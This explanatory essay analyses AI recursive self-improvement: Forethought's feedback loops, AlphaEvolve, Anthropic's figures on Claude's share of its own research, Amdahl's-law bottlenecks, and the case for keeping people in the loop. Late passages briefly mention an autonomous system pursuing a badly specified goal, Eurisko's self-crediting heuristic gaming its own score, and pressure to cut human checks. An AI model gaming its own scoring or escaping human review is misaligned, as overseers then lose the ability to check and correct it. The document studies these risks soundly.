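Drawing the boundary around one laboratory also leaves out the companies that supply its chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the wider system into three loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software. In the second, AI designs better chips, which run better AI. In the third, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories.

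| Loop | Work that AI would have to take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 using energy captured on Earth |

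The last column measures effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were more chips. If past trends continued, twelve factors of ten would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, both early language models. The odds apply only if AI already does all the work in the loop, and they don't account for regulation or war. The numbers are judgements more than measurements, and Forethought calls them very rough.

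The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Chip production scores highest. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles how much they can build, and any improvement in their design pushes the loop over the threshold. Software isn't guaranteed to cross it, because doubling the research doesn't always double the efficiency of the programs. But researchers can use a software improvement within months, while a new factory takes years.

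Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate their own training data. Chip research requires physical experiments and specialised knowledge held at other companies, where masters pass it to apprentices. Chip production needs robots that can do everything from mining to running a factory, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

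The loops would also combine. Forethought estimates about a 75% chance that software and chip technology would accelerate together, and about 90% for all three loops. Progress could therefore still accelerate if the software loop stalled. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and the hardware loops take over later. In another, software and chip design aren't enough, and acceleration starts slowly once robots can build the factories. Ord's point about generation times applies most strongly to this last scenario, since each cycle would initially take years.

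### What AlphaEvolve gave back to its own models

One of the clearest public examples of an AI system improving its own foundations is a coding agent from Google's AI laboratory, which announced it in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It searches for better algorithms by a kind of artificial evolution:

1. A human programmer sets the task, supplies some starting code, and provides an automatic test that scores any program.
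2. The system picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into prompts.
3. Two of Google's Gemini models suggest changes. The faster one produces many ideas and the stronger one produces fewer, better ones.
4. The system runs the new programs and scores them.
5. The best go into the database, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The first step comes from *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in cryptography. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a similar search to edit its own tools, whereas AlphaEvolve works on whatever algorithm people give it, including part of the software that trains Gemini.

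Training a model consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split one of these multiplications into smaller pieces, which made that routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, gave both figures in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, and it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming Google chip. AlphaEvolve therefore contributed to the first two of Forethought's loops, though only slightly to the second.

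The improvement does feed back to its source, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. Applying the intervention test means removing the faster routine, which would make a three-month training run almost a day longer. The saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but the loop is very weak, because halving the training time would take about 70 separate savings of 1%.

The effect was so small because the routine was a small part of training. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if that saved 1% of total training time, the routine accounted for only about 5% of it. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the routine infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

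Faster multiplication produces the same model sooner, so the change isn't redesign in the sense used so far, either. Gemini's designers could use the saved computing time for a larger model or more experiments, but the routine itself doesn't make Gemini better at finding the next faster routine.

AlphaEvolve may have helped more by saving people's time. Google DeepMind says the system cut the time needed to optimise such routines from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Nobody has published how much sooner the next Gemini arrived as a result. All these figures date from May 2025, so they measure an early loop and don't show the limit of what later models can do.

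### How much of the work does Claude do?

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how its models contribute to their own development. The evidence is all self-reported, and the metrics measure quite different things.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It may be a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Company leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code.

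The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, since more code isn't the same as more progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, with good reason, since METR has found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, put the gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

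Anthropic also gives each new model the same task: make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

These results show a large improvement in Claude, but they don't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. As the company points out, the possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. AlphaEvolve's 1% improvement was to code from a real training system that experts had already worked on. The two systems and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but anyone estimating the strength of the feedback loop needs a figure like AlphaEvolve's, measured on that kind of code.

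Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person took the work in an unhelpful direction. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the person had done. It judged the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

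The researchers had already gone wrong at these moments, so even a mediocre adviser might often have beaten them. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that the models improved, because they were compared on the same moments, but it isn't evidence that Claude chooses better than researchers in general. Claude also scored the suggestions, so an error in its judgement could affect both the suggestions and their scores. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic is an extreme example of how self-scoring can go wrong, though there is no sign that anything similar happened here.

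Anthropic's most ambitious trial had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all of the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

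### Tests of AI as a researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These goals aren't evidence of what AI can do, and test results so far are mixed.

Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra described four attempts to have language models do research autonomously in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026). According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, the models were weak both at choosing ideas and at carrying them out. Four attempts are very few, and Anthropic gives a more favourable account of execution, describing Claude as much better at carrying out a plan than at deciding what is worth doing. Chenglei Si and colleagues, however, found in 2025 that raters thought highly of AI-generated research ideas compared with human ones. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because an idea can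 impress raters and still fail when someone tries it.

The evidence in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, is also mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but solved few complex debugging problems. These test problems also differ from those that come up in training a real language model, so neither result directly shows how much the models speed up research.

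Outsiders can't settle the question with the data now available. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can see the most advanced work only through what the companies choose to publish. Cunningham's group found no data on how much the companies spend running models for their own research. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

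### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose AI makes part of a research project instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. If the automated part used to take up a share f of the time, the project now takes 1 − f of its old time, so the total speed-up is

1/(1 − f).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the time that becomes instantaneous | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
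| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Automated work still takes some time. If a fraction f of the work is automated and runs s times as fast, the whole project runs 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast. With 80% of the work running ten times as fast, the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. It would run five times as fast if the automated work took no time.

If a company reported that its AI led 26% of its research projects, we couldn't use that figure as f in the formula and conclude that the AI could have made research at most 1.35 times as fast. The 26% is a share of work sorted by who leads it, while f is a share of the time that the work used to take. A project that the AI leads still needs computing time and human supervision, and the AI may also speed up the other projects. Some of the work that it leads might never have happened otherwise, so automating it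 saves no time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, which nobody was going to spend on it.

The 80% figure for merged code also measures output rather than time. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, of which Claude wrote 640. Most of Claude's lines add to the old output rather than replace lines the engineer used to write. Even if Claude had taken over all of the code writing, the fivefold limit would apply only if writing code had once taken 80% of research time. Much of that time went on waiting for experiments, reading results and arguing about what to try next.

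To find f, a company would have to record how long each stage of a typical project took before AI and see which stages still take as long. Anthropic has described two such stages. Its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. Claude can do some of the reviewing. The company calculated that an automatic Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

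Under this formula, people can also become a bigger bottleneck as their share of the work shrinks. If AI instantly does 80% of a 100-day project, the project still takes 20 days, all of them human work. Automating ten of those days would double the speed. Going from 98% to 99% automation also doubles the maximum speedup, from 50 to 100 times, so automating the last few human tasks could increase the speed more than all the automation before it.

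If f is fixed, the formula gives a one-off gain in speed rather than runaway improvement. With f stuck at 95%, research would never go more than 20 times as fast, however much models improved. Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each person will steer much more work than before. That doesn't follow if the pace of steering stays the same. Research would speed up enormously and then stay at the higher speed. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to keep taking over more of the steering, or keep making people faster at it.

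### Is the feedback strong enough?

Amdahl's law gives a limit on speed, but it doesn't show whether each gain is large enough to sustain the next. In the best public attempt to calculate that, Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. They estimated a 9% gain in research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but their model requires 15%.

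The 9% estimate comes from comparing two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's survey answers suggest, the average gain was 9% per point. Passing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise over the same 16 points.

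Two assumptions behind the estimate favour a strong feedback loop. One is that the fourfold figure is accurate. The other is that a gain in people's productivity produces an equal gain in research effort, although research also needs computing power. If labour counted for half of the effort, a fourfold gain in what people produce would only double research effort, and the estimate would fall from 9% to about 4% a point.

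The estimate may also be too low, because an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The authors expect the effect to be rising, and say that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The threshold is also uncertain. It is based on an estimate that the efficiency of AI software triples each year in the main stage of training. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. Using that figure roughly doubles the returns to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. The threshold could just as easily be too low, because research inputs may be growing faster than the assumed threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent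 on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs were growing sixfold a year, the returns would be lower and the threshold would rise to about 25%.

So the finding is weaker than the phrase "not currently strong enough" implies. It is reasonable evidence that the loop wasn't far above the threshold over those 16 points. But we can't determine from it whether the loop was slightly above or below the threshold by late 2026, and it gives little guidance about 2027.

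Several things could keep the loop weak even as models improve. Agents may find the easy optimisations quickly and then run out, a pattern researchers have often noticed informally. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from better training data, and some of the gains from filtering data can happen only once. Models might also become very good at optimising anything with a clear score but remain poor at finding major new ideas. People could also stop the process for their own reasons. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

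Forecasts made before the latest results varied a lot. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two questions are different, since a system could build its successor without tripling the growth rate. Clark also works for a company that is trying to build such a system, which gives him better information than most people and more reason to expect success.

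### Should people stay in the loop?

If people become the slowest part of a laboratory, its managers will want to remove them from the research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who did the work at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, argue that this would be a mistake. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, and to measure and train that skill as deliberately as developers now train coding. Under this approach, which they call "co-improvement", people and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse failures together, and each would make the other more capable.

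Weston and Foerster claim that a partnership between people and AI would be both faster and safer than full automation. They argue it would be faster because people and AI are good at different things. Progress in AI has often needed a new method and new data together, as in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet made its breakthrough on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Finding such combinations took people years of work and many dead ends. Weston and Foerster think current AI is too immature to find the next ones alone, so a partnership should find them sooner.

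This is plausible for 2026. It fits the weaknesses that Trehan and Chopra found and Claude's poor record against researchers who were already on the right track. But the argument holds only for a limited time. Its proponents come close to saying so themselves, since they expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. Once a model chooses research problems as well as its human partner does, waiting for the partner only slows the model down.

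Favaro and Clark think that time may be coming. They argue that AI rarely advances through brilliant new ideas, which arrive years apart. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. They also suspect that models will eventually acquire research taste, just as they learned to explain jokes. Their evidence for this is thin so far. It is mainly the 64% result, which comes from moments chosen because a person had made a mistake.

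The safety argument for co-improvement applies even if people aren't useful to the research. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, and people who take part in every step have more chances to notice. Weston and Foerster add that collaborators could use AI to find flaws in its own design. Safety is a better reason than speed for keeping people involved, but checking limits how fast research can go. By the bottleneck calculation, if checking takes 5% of the old research time and can't be hurried, research can go at most 20 times as fast. A company that cuts the checks to 1% could go up to 100 times as fast. Competition would therefore push every company to check less unless something prevents them all from doing so.

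A twentyfold speed-up would also give reviewers a year's research to check every two and a half weeks. They would have to either understand it much faster than they do now or approve things they don't understand. Co-improvement aims to help with this by making people more capable too, but the paper proposing it offers no evidence yet that it can do so at anything like that rate. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no reason they can see, and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.
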